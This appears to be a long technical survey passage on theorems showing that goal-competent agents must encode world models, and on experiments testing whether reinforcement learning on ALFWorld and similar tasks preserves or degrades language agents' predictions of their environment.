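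Suppose an agent chooses between betting on an event and entering a lottery, for each of ten lotteries with chances of winning of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. If it knows the event has a probability of 70%, it prefers the event to the seven lotteries with chances up to 65%, so the estimate of the event's probability is 7/10. With K evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the error is at most 1/(2K), or 0.05 here. If the agent's average regret (its average relative shortfall from the best chance of winning) is δ̄, the mean squared error is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries, an average regret of 1% allows a typical error of up to 0.15.

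A one-step choice can help reveal a probability if the agent has to compare that probability with odds that we know and can vary. Long goals are therefore not essential.

### What an optimal policy for one reward reveals

Most reinforcement learning uses one reward function instead of a large family of goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, computed how much an optimal policy then reveals about the environment. Their observer starts with no knowledge of the transition probabilities, treating all possible environments as equally likely, and then learns which deterministic policy is optimal for a known reward. If there are S states and A actions, the observer gains exactly

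S · log₂ A bits

A policy of this kind picks one of A actions in each of S states, so there are A^S policies. Swapping the effects of two actions in a state turns an environment where one policy is optimal into an environment where another is. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, apart from a negligible share where policies tie. Knowing which policy is optimal narrows the possible environments to one of A^S equal parts.

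With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy gives 46.4 bits of information about the environment, just enough to name one action in each state. A full description of the environment needs 1,900 independent probabilities, 19 for each of the 100 combinations of state and action, so the policy constrains the environment only loosely. With two actions, the policy gives one bit per state, which identifies the better action there.

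The result is the same for every reward that differs between at least two states, whether the reward is summed over a fixed period, discounted or averaged over time (with a minor condition for a period of one step). The optimal policies for 100 different rewards can give at most 100 times as much information as the policy for one. The result is a minimum for what an agent must know to act optimally on one reward, and the agent may know much more. The proof does not cover policies that are random, use memory or are slightly worse than optimal.

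Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) study an intermediate case in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*. They prove that agents able to carry out intentions stated in language must have a partial world model, which covers the states and actions relevant to those intentions. In their tests on tabletop robotics tasks, partial models reduced the number of options to search and led to higher rewards than full models.

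### An experiment that breaks the assumptions

Richens and colleagues tested their extraction method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions, with ten agents for each amount.

They used a simpler version of the procedure, which makes the agent choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. If P = 0.7, three successes in a row (34%) are more likely than one failure (30%), but four successes in a row (24%) are less likely. These two choices alone show that P is between about 0.682 and 0.725. The table shows the average error of the extracted probabilities for each maximum goal depth.

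| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The agents failed completely at some goals however much training they had, so their worst-case δ was 1, for which the theorem guarantees nothing. The extraction still worked well on average, and its error shrank roughly as 1/√n as the agents became competent at deeper goals. Low average regret seems to be enough for the extraction to work in practice, at least in an environment this small.

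The experiment is weaker evidence on whether agents develop world models on their own, because these agents were designed to have one. They estimated the transition probabilities from their training steps and used those estimates to plan. The extraction program received only their choices, so the test shows that behaviour can reveal a model that is already there.

The extraction procedure probably recovers the agent's own model, including its mistakes. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times, and in 500 steps about five times. If an outcome has a probability of 20%, an estimate from 100 observations is off by about 0.03 on average, and one from five observations by about 0.13. These figures are close to the errors at depth 600 after 10,000 and 500 steps, so most of the remaining error may come from the agents' limited experience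 and not from the extraction. Richens and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for agents that act nearly optimally according to their own model. The procedure then recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate.

### Random policies

The original proof assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation, but language models usually sample their outputs. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to random policies, provided δ is below 1/2.

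The condition is needed because an agent could toss a coin between the two alternatives. If their chances of success are 62% and 38%, it succeeds 50% of the time on average, which is more than half of 62%. For any two chances that add up to 100%, a coin toss succeeds at least half as often as the better alternative. An agent with δ = 1/2 can therefore toss a coin at every r and reveal nothing about P.

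Below that limit, the agent has to favour the better alternative whenever the difference is large enough. With δ = 0.2, the robot with the cup must choose "at most eight" at least 76% of the time at r = 8. We can then look for the r at which the policy starts to prefer "at most r", even though it sometimes presses the other button. The error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ))

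For P = 0.7 and 1,000 trials, this gives 0.020 at δ = 0.1, compared with 0.015 for a deterministic policy. At δ = 0.49, it gives 0.044, compared with 0.020. Randomness therefore weakens the guarantee, and the effect becomes severe as δ approaches 1/2.

Cifuentes also reduced the range of goals that the agent has to master. A goal such as "at most seven successes in ten trials" combines many alternatives, one for each sequence of successes and failures that satisfies it. He proves that goals with only two alternatives, a run of successes or a run of failures, are enough. For deterministic agents with δ below 1/2, the error then shrinks in proportion to log n/n, which is faster than the general bound of Richens and colleagues.

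Nayebi requires competence only on average across goals, not on every goal, and also allows random policies. In the original theorem, the error in the estimate shrinks toward zero as goals get longer, for any δ below 1. In Nayebi's version, an agent with an average regret of 2% can be completely wrong at 2% of the thresholds however many trials there are, so the estimate can stay about 0.02 off. That is still fairly accurate, and average competence is much easier to check than competence at every goal.

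### Agents that see only part of the state

Real agents rarely see the full state of their environment. Cifuentes proves that his result for random policies still holds when the agent has only partial information, as long as the goals refer to the true states. Strangely, this means that even an agent that sees all states as identical must know the transition probabilities to be nearly optimal at these goals.

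Cifuentes explains that the goals demand almost no skill after the first action. An agent that moves at random will eventually reach the right state and try the right action there as many times as necessary. With no time limit, this works as well as any other strategy, and the agent may achieve the goal without noticing. The only real decision is which alternative to commit to at the start, and that depends on P. Cifuentes suggests that the result might fail if slow success counted for less. It does fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes. If every state looks the same to the agent, the optimal policy for such goals does not depend on the transition probabilities.

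Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, obtain a more natural result by assuming that the environment can be reset to its starting point. (A POMDP is a decision process whose state the agent cannot fully observe.) With resets, one can recreate the same history and test the agent from there repeatedly. Any agent that is optimal for a rich enough class of goals must then have a model that predicts its future observations. Accepting a situation close to the intended one, instead of requiring an exact match, adds a small, bounded error and greatly reduces the number of samples needed.

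*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that does not know which of several environments it is in. For example, two mazes might have an identical junction, with the exit to the left in one maze and to the right in the other. An agent whose memory is in the same state at both junctions will behave the same way at both, so it will often go wrong in at least one maze. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both mazes must therefore remember something that tells them apart.

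They also give a minimum difference between the memories. Suppose the agent has at least a 90% chance of reaching the junction, a wrong turn there loses 1 unit of reward, and discounting multiplies that loss by 0.9. If the agent falls at most 0.081 units short of the optimum in each maze, the two distributions of memory states must differ by at least 0.8, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

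This memory need not be a model of either maze, since "exit on the left" would be enough. To recover the transition probabilities, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that the memory contains enough information to predict how well the agent could do at a set of additional goals. These goals test what happens after a single action. If they test only coarse features of the next state, only those features can be recovered.

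### In what sense does the policy contain a model?

Before these results, people usually cited a 1970 theorem by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, known for the conclusion that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues argue that the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby interpret this policy as a model because it assigns an action to each state.

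A policy can be deterministic and regulate perfectly, yet contain no information about the environment. If the same valve setting keeps a tank at the right level in all conditions, a controller that always uses that setting is a perfect regulator. Its policy would be the same whether the conditions were stable or changed every minute. For a policy to count as meaningful evidence of a model, Richens and colleagues require it to determine the probabilities of future states, which the constant controller's policy does not do. Zero entropy is therefore not evidence for or against the presence of a model.

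The theorem shows that the policy contains information about the transition probabilities, but not that the agent uses it to plan. A table that listed the right first action for every goal would satisfy the theorem's conditions, and the same procedure would extract the transition probabilities from it. The theorem also applies to agents designed without a separate component that predicts the next state.

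Harwood and colleagues also object that the goals are unnatural, and the goals do resemble exam questions about probability. Choosing correctly between "at most six" and "more than six" for every transition is close to knowing the transition probabilities by definition. This makes the theorem less surprising, but not wrong. Its practical importance depends on whether the tasks that real agents learn require similar comparisons with sufficiently varied thresholds.

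The extracted model predicts what will happen after an action, but it does not determine what would have happened after a different one. Nayebi gives an example with two actions. In one environment, a hidden coin toss decides the next state whatever the agent does. In another, one of the actions reverses the result of the toss. In both environments, each outcome has a 50% probability after either action, so the transition probabilities are identical. But if the agent had taken the other action, the result would have been the same in the first environment and the opposite in the second.

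Knowledge that this procedure recovers is unexpressed in the sense used earlier, since changing the agent's goals is enough to bring it out. A failure to recover knowledge would be harder to interpret. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent might know its environment well and still perform badly because it makes planning mistakes. A probe of its activations could then find knowledge that its choices do not reveal.

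## Do those theorems apply to language models trained by reinforcement learning?

Researchers already apply the main theorem to language models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a language model to simulate terminals, websites and other software environments, cites it as proof that general-purpose agents need a world model. In two experiments that compared language agents before and after reinforcement learning on tasks, the agents got worse at predicting what their actions would do, while their success rates rose steeply. Such losses do not contradict the theorem, but nobody has shown that a language model meets its conditions.

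### Forecasts and choices

An agent's transcript alternates between actions, which the model writes, and observations, which the environment returns. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes a policy and an environment model as two conditional distributions of one joint distribution over actions and observations. The policy gives the probability of the next action given the history and the goal, and the environment model gives the probability of the next observation given the history and the action. A language model produces both through the same output layer, so the meaning of a token's probability depends on whether the token is part of an action or an observation.

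In a base model, the probabilities of the agent's actions and of the terminal's replies are both forecasts. The probability of "delete the file" estimates how often the people or programs behind such transcripts deleted the file at that point. After reinforcement learning, that probability determines how often the agent deletes the file, while the probabilities of the terminal's replies are still forecasts. Low entropy in the actions is therefore not evidence that the agent lacks graded beliefs about their results. The robot in the previous section, for example, had graded beliefs but never varied its choice.

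*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) shows this change in small models trained from scratch on puzzle games. A player that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule played those games, so the researchers knew the exact strength of the evidence and the best decision at every step. Before reinforcement learning, the models switched to another option after a failure about as often as the Bayesian player did. Rewarding successful outcomes then moved them towards the optimal policy, so they switched more often where switching helped and less often where it did not.

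Worse prediction of human text does not contradict the theorems either, because they concern the effects of an agent's actions. But when an agent's environment includes people, as in negotiation, modeling the environment includes predicting the other side's next reply. Shapira and colleagues found that post-trained models predict people badly in repeated bargaining, which would be a weakness in such an agent's environment model. If the weakness is real and not just a result of prompting, the theorems imply that the agent cannot be close to optimal at a wide range of long goals involving those people.

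### What the conditions would require

Reinforcement learning on questions with one checkable answer resembles the case of immediate goals, where an optimal agent need not know any probabilities. The model answers, receives a reward of 0 or 1, and the episode ends, so it only has to know which answer is most likely to be right. Such training may leave the model's knowledge of probabilities intact, but the theorems give no reason to expect that.

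This is still true when the model reasons at length before answering. Each token is an action, but all it does is extend the text by that token, so there are no uncertain transitions to learn about.

Agents that use a computer or move through a simulated house are closer to the theorems' setting, but they often break the assumption that every state can be reached from every other. An agent that has sent an email or deleted the only copy of a file cannot return to the earlier state. Websites also change over time, while the theorems assume fixed transition probabilities.

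Competence at the required goals is even harder to establish. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, tested agents on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks that allows up to 50 steps per task. Their best agent, based on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, completed 91.8% of the tasks, including 98.6% of those that required cleaning an object and putting it away and 84.3% of those that required finding and placing two objects.

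If a perfect agent could complete every task, the shortfall on the hardest type is about 16%. This shortfall is not the theorem's δ, which limits the failure rate on every single goal. An agent that averages 84.3% may never complete some tasks, and for those tasks δ would be 1. Setting the goal depth n to 50 would also be wrong.

The depth n counts simple goals, not steps. "Heat an apple and put it in the garbage can" is a chain of about three: eventually hold the apple, eventually heat it, eventually put it in the can. Even if δ really were 0.16 for all goals of depth 3, the error allowed for a transition probability of 0.7 would be

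√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / (2 × 0.84)) = 0.50

The true value could be 0.7 and the extracted one 0.2. Guaranteeing useful accuracy requires goals with a depth in the hundreds, such as "at most 70 successes in 100 trials", and ALFWorld has none. Richens and colleagues point out that the proof uses only about n goals, so an evaluator would not have to test every possible goal. But these are the counting goals, and high scores on ordinary tasks are no substitute for testing them.

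Language models that sample their actions have random policies, for which Cifuentes's theorem also requires δ below 1/2. A smaller agent that Lu and colleagues trained with GRPO completed 70.0% of tasks overall but only 47.8% of those with two objects. If all the two-object tasks are solvable, this agent doesn't meet the condition, because it failed more than half of them.

### Better scores with worse predictions

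Lu and colleagues also tested whether task rewards improve an agent's model of its environment. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct 256 unseen ALFWorld cases, each with a history and an action, and measured its perplexity on the observation that followed. They also asked it to pick the true observation from eight candidates. The other seven were the results of different actions in the same state. Random guessing would have an accuracy of 12.5%.

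| Training | Tasks completed | Perplexity | Right observation picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on this task | 4.1% | 1.81 | 28% |
| GRPO | 70.0% | 1.98 | 22% |
| GRPO plus observation prediction | 77.9% | 1.38 | 42% |

GRPO made the agent 17 times as successful but made its predictions worse by 0.13 bits per token. The drop from 28% to 22% is only about 15 cases and could be due to chance, but it is in the same direction. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the comparison leaves out any loss that happened before the task training.

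*How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Reinforcement learning on ALFWorld raised the model's success rate from 17.7% to 78.3%. On 512 held-out transitions, it also raised the entropy of the model's predictions at the tokens of the true next state. The paper calls this a loss of calibration, but entropy measures only how spread out the predictions are, so this is weaker evidence than the higher perplexity. The result does show that entropy can move in opposite directions in one network, because the agent's behaviour became much narrower. The agent passed through 8.1 different states per task instead of 14.8, and took 12.6 turns instead of 28.0.

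The higher scores therefore cannot have come from better next-observation predictions of the kind these tests measure. The agents may have made better use of what they already knew about kitchens and cupboards, or learned which actions the simulator accepts. Experiments on models that solve cube puzzles support the first possibility. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) varied how much small models were trained to predict the cube's state, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning. The more accurately a probe could read the cube's state from a model's activations, the more the model gained from reinforcement learning. On the 3×3 cube, the correlation between probe accuracy and task accuracy was 0.96 before reinforcement learning and 0.98 after it.

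Neither ALFWorld result conflicts with the theorems, which derive a model from the agent's choices over many goals. The ALFWorld agents had a handful of task types, and the researchers measured predictions that the agents wrote or scored as text. An agent could become worse at describing in text what it will see when it opens a drawer and still choose the right drawer. The proof does not require the agent to be able to report what its model contains, and Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent knows this in any deeper sense.

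### Training on observations as well as actions

Ordinary reinforcement learning computes its loss only on the tokens that the model wrote. Nothing in it maintains the predictions of the observations, so updates for the actions can disturb them. The remedy that Lu and colleagues tested is to add a prediction loss on the observations that the agent receives during training anyway:

L = L_RL + λ · L_WM

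The first term is the usual loss on the actions, and the second is the loss on the observations. Each action comes before its observation in the text and cannot depend on it, so the model never has to act and predict from the same context. Adding the second term increased training time and memory by about 2% and did not change how the agent runs after training.

The method uses only the 75% of transitions where the agent's action had the highest entropy, because the model learns less from routine actions. For each group of attempts, it sets the weight λ to 1 minus the ratio of the average return to the maximum, so λ is 0.2 when the attempts average 80% of the maximum. It also replaces log loss with 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that appeared.

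The last change addresses unpredictable observations, such as the random product codes on pages in WebShop, a simulated online store. For a token with probability p = 0.001, log loss pushes up the token's score with a strength of 1 − p, or 0.999, while the new loss pushes with a strength of p(1 − p), or about 0.001. The new loss also excludes tokens with a probability above 20%. GRPO alone had success rates of 70.0% on ALFWorld and 60.6% on WebShop. Adding ordinary log loss lowered them to 68.5% and 57.2%, while adding the new loss raised them to 77.9% and 68.6%.

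This loss lacks the property that makes pretraining favour calibration. If a token follows in 70% of cases, the average of 1 − p is lowest when the model gives it a probability of 100%, just as with a reward for correct answers. The 20% limit stops the probability from rising long before it reaches 100%, but does not move it towards 70%. The lower perplexity in the table shows that the predictions still improved, but not that this training teaches accurate transition probabilities.

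The gains were largest for weak agents. With GRPO alone, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model completed only 4.0% of WebShop tasks because it almost never earned a reward to learn from. With the added loss, it completed 62.2%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ALFWorld, success rose only from 77.6% to 80.6%, which is within the variation between training runs. The added loss also helped in an environment the agent had not trained in, as one would expect if a world model matters most for generality. After training only on ALFWorld, the 1.5-billion-parameter agent completed 5.7% of WebShop tasks with GRPO alone and 10.8% with the added loss.

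Results from other groups vary. *ECHO* (2026) adds ordinary log loss on the terminal's output to GRPO and reports that this roughly doubled single-attempt success on TerminalBench-2.0, a test of command-line tasks. *Model What Matters* (2026) found that ECHO was unstable on question answering and web tasks, sometimes doing worse than reinforcement learning alone, and got steadier gains by predicting only the parts of an observation that matter for later decisions. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) likewise argues that what an observation contains may have little to do with which action to choose. Its choice of prediction targets raised success by up to about 6 points over predicting whole observations. An agent seems to need only a partial model, as in the theorem by Khetarpal and colleagues, and training it to predict everything can waste effort.

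In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence that the gains don't come from better prediction. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to predict ALFWorld observations, without any reward for completing tasks. They rewarded one copy for predictions that resembled the true next observation, another for predictions that resembled an observation from a different transition, and a third by coin flip. A judge model then rated each copy's predictions.

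| Reward | Tasks completed | Correct predictions | Failed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.5% | 45.8% | 63.3% |
| True observation | 37.3% | 57.0% | 19.4% |
| Wrong observation | 34.6% | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Coin flip | 30.4% | 52.8% | 19.5% |

Training on wrong observations tripled the success rate while making the predictions much worse. When the prompt did not list the allowed actions, the copy trained on true observations did worst of the three, completing 9.0% of tasks against 14.5% and 14.3% for the others. Training may have helped by reducing wasted steps. The untrained model spent nearly two thirds of its steps on actions that did not execute (last column of the table), and all three kinds of training reduced this, along with the tendency to repeat the same steps in a loop. An agent can learn to avoid both errors without learning anything new about kitchens.

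Lu and colleagues ran a similar control and got a different result. When they shuffled the observations among the actions, success on ALFWorld was 72.2%, close to the 70.0% of GRPO alone and well below the 77.9% with correct pairs. The two results are compatible if task rewards had already taught these agents to produce valid actions, so that the extra loss could mainly add correct information about the environment. The wrong predictions in the other experiment may also partly reflect what the model learned to write rather than what it knew, since the training rewarded it for writing something false.

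One network can evidently learn both to act and to predict. Xu and colleagues compared the weight changes from training on prediction with those from training on task rewards. Both updates responded to similar input features, but their outputs pointed in largely different directions. An agent that learned to predict first and then to complete tasks kept most of its improvement in prediction. It completed 84.4% of tasks, compared with 78.3% for an agent trained on task rewards alone. Removing the prediction update's 500 leading output directions from its task-reward update did not lower its success rate. The prediction stage also used reinforcement learning, following the method of *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), which rewards a predicted state for being close in meaning to the real one. The damage to prediction therefore comes from leaving it out of the reward,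 not from reinforcement learning itself.

### Putting threshold choices to both models

The theorems suggest a way to test whether a trained model still has a graded belief that its answers no longer show. Researchers would choose events whose frequencies they know and that the base model could have learned about, such as whether a common command succeeds on a standard machine. As in Nayebi's proof, the model would choose between a bet on the event and a lottery for the same prize, with the lottery's stated chance of winning varied. The chance at which the model switches between them is its implied probability. Researchers would give the same choices to the base model and the model trained from it, then compare the switching points with each other and with the true frequencies.

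This separates the belief from the randomness of the choice. Suppose two models both hold that an event has a probability of 70%, and that the log odds of choosing the event equal β times the difference between the log odds of the event and those of the lottery. A small β makes the choices noisy and a large β makes them nearly deterministic. With β = 1 for the base model and β = 10 for the trained one, they would choose the event this often:

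| Chance of winning the lottery | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 61% | 98.8% |
| 70% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 37% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 21% | under 0.1% |

The whole column shows that the trained model has kept the 70% belief, because it still switches at 70%, although the first row alone suggests otherwise. If training had distorted the belief, the model would switch at a different point. If the model no longer distinguished between events, it would switch at the same point for all of them, so the test needs events with a wide range of frequencies. Cifuentes's simpler goals allow a version of the test without lotteries, in which the model chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures.

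No study has yet run this test on a base model and the model trained from it. The closest is *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, in which Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 16 prompts about each of 1,500 cases. The cases were patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments with unknown results. They asked how likely the event was in three of the prompts and asked for a decision in the other 13.

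Twelve of the decisions came in four sets of three, and the decisions in each set had the same probability threshold. For example, a model might be told to act if the probability exceeds 20%, told to treat a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins four points or loses one. In all three, an agent that maximizes its expected score should act only when the probability exceeds 20%. The other sets had thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33%.

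Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single number per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict all its responses. For the most capable models, a number inferred from one group of responses correctly ranked the model's other responses in roughly 80–95% of comparisons. For the best models, the probability the model stated when asked had over 90% of this predictive power. GPT-5.6 Terra also switched decisions close to the instructed thresholds in all three versions. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B followed the thresholds less closely, and weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was a bet.

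These results show that a released model can make sharp choices and still behave as if it had graded beliefs. They do not show whether training preserved, improved or created those beliefs, because the study includes no pairs of base and trained models. The decisions also concern unknown facts, not the effects of the model's own actions. When Smolin and Wilder sampled several lines of reasoning about the same case, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences between those lines of reasoning. A comparison of base and trained models would therefore have to average over many such samples.

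Other studies show how the test could go wrong. In *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), six small models often chose an action that contradicted the belief they stated in the same response, and their stated beliefs shifted when the prompt mentioned payoffs. For such models, an implied probability might depend on the stakes. Attitudes to risk could also affect the result. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found that some models consistently turn similar beliefs into similar decisions, while Grok 4 varied more. Offering the same prize in the event and in the lottery largely avoids this problem, because even a cautious agent should then take the likelier option. Choices can also be systematic without any probabilities. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), simple models of how a language model weighs four attributes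 of each option predicted its choices in new cases.

The closest comparison across training stages is *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025), which fitted standard economic models of risky choice to language models. Instruction-tuned models fitted them, but base models and models trained with RLHF deviated from all the economic models. If neither a base model nor the model trained from it chooses consistently, their switching points will be hard to interpret. The small puzzle-playing models in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* would be a good place to start, because the correct probabilities are known exactly and there are versions of the same models from before and after reinforcement learning.
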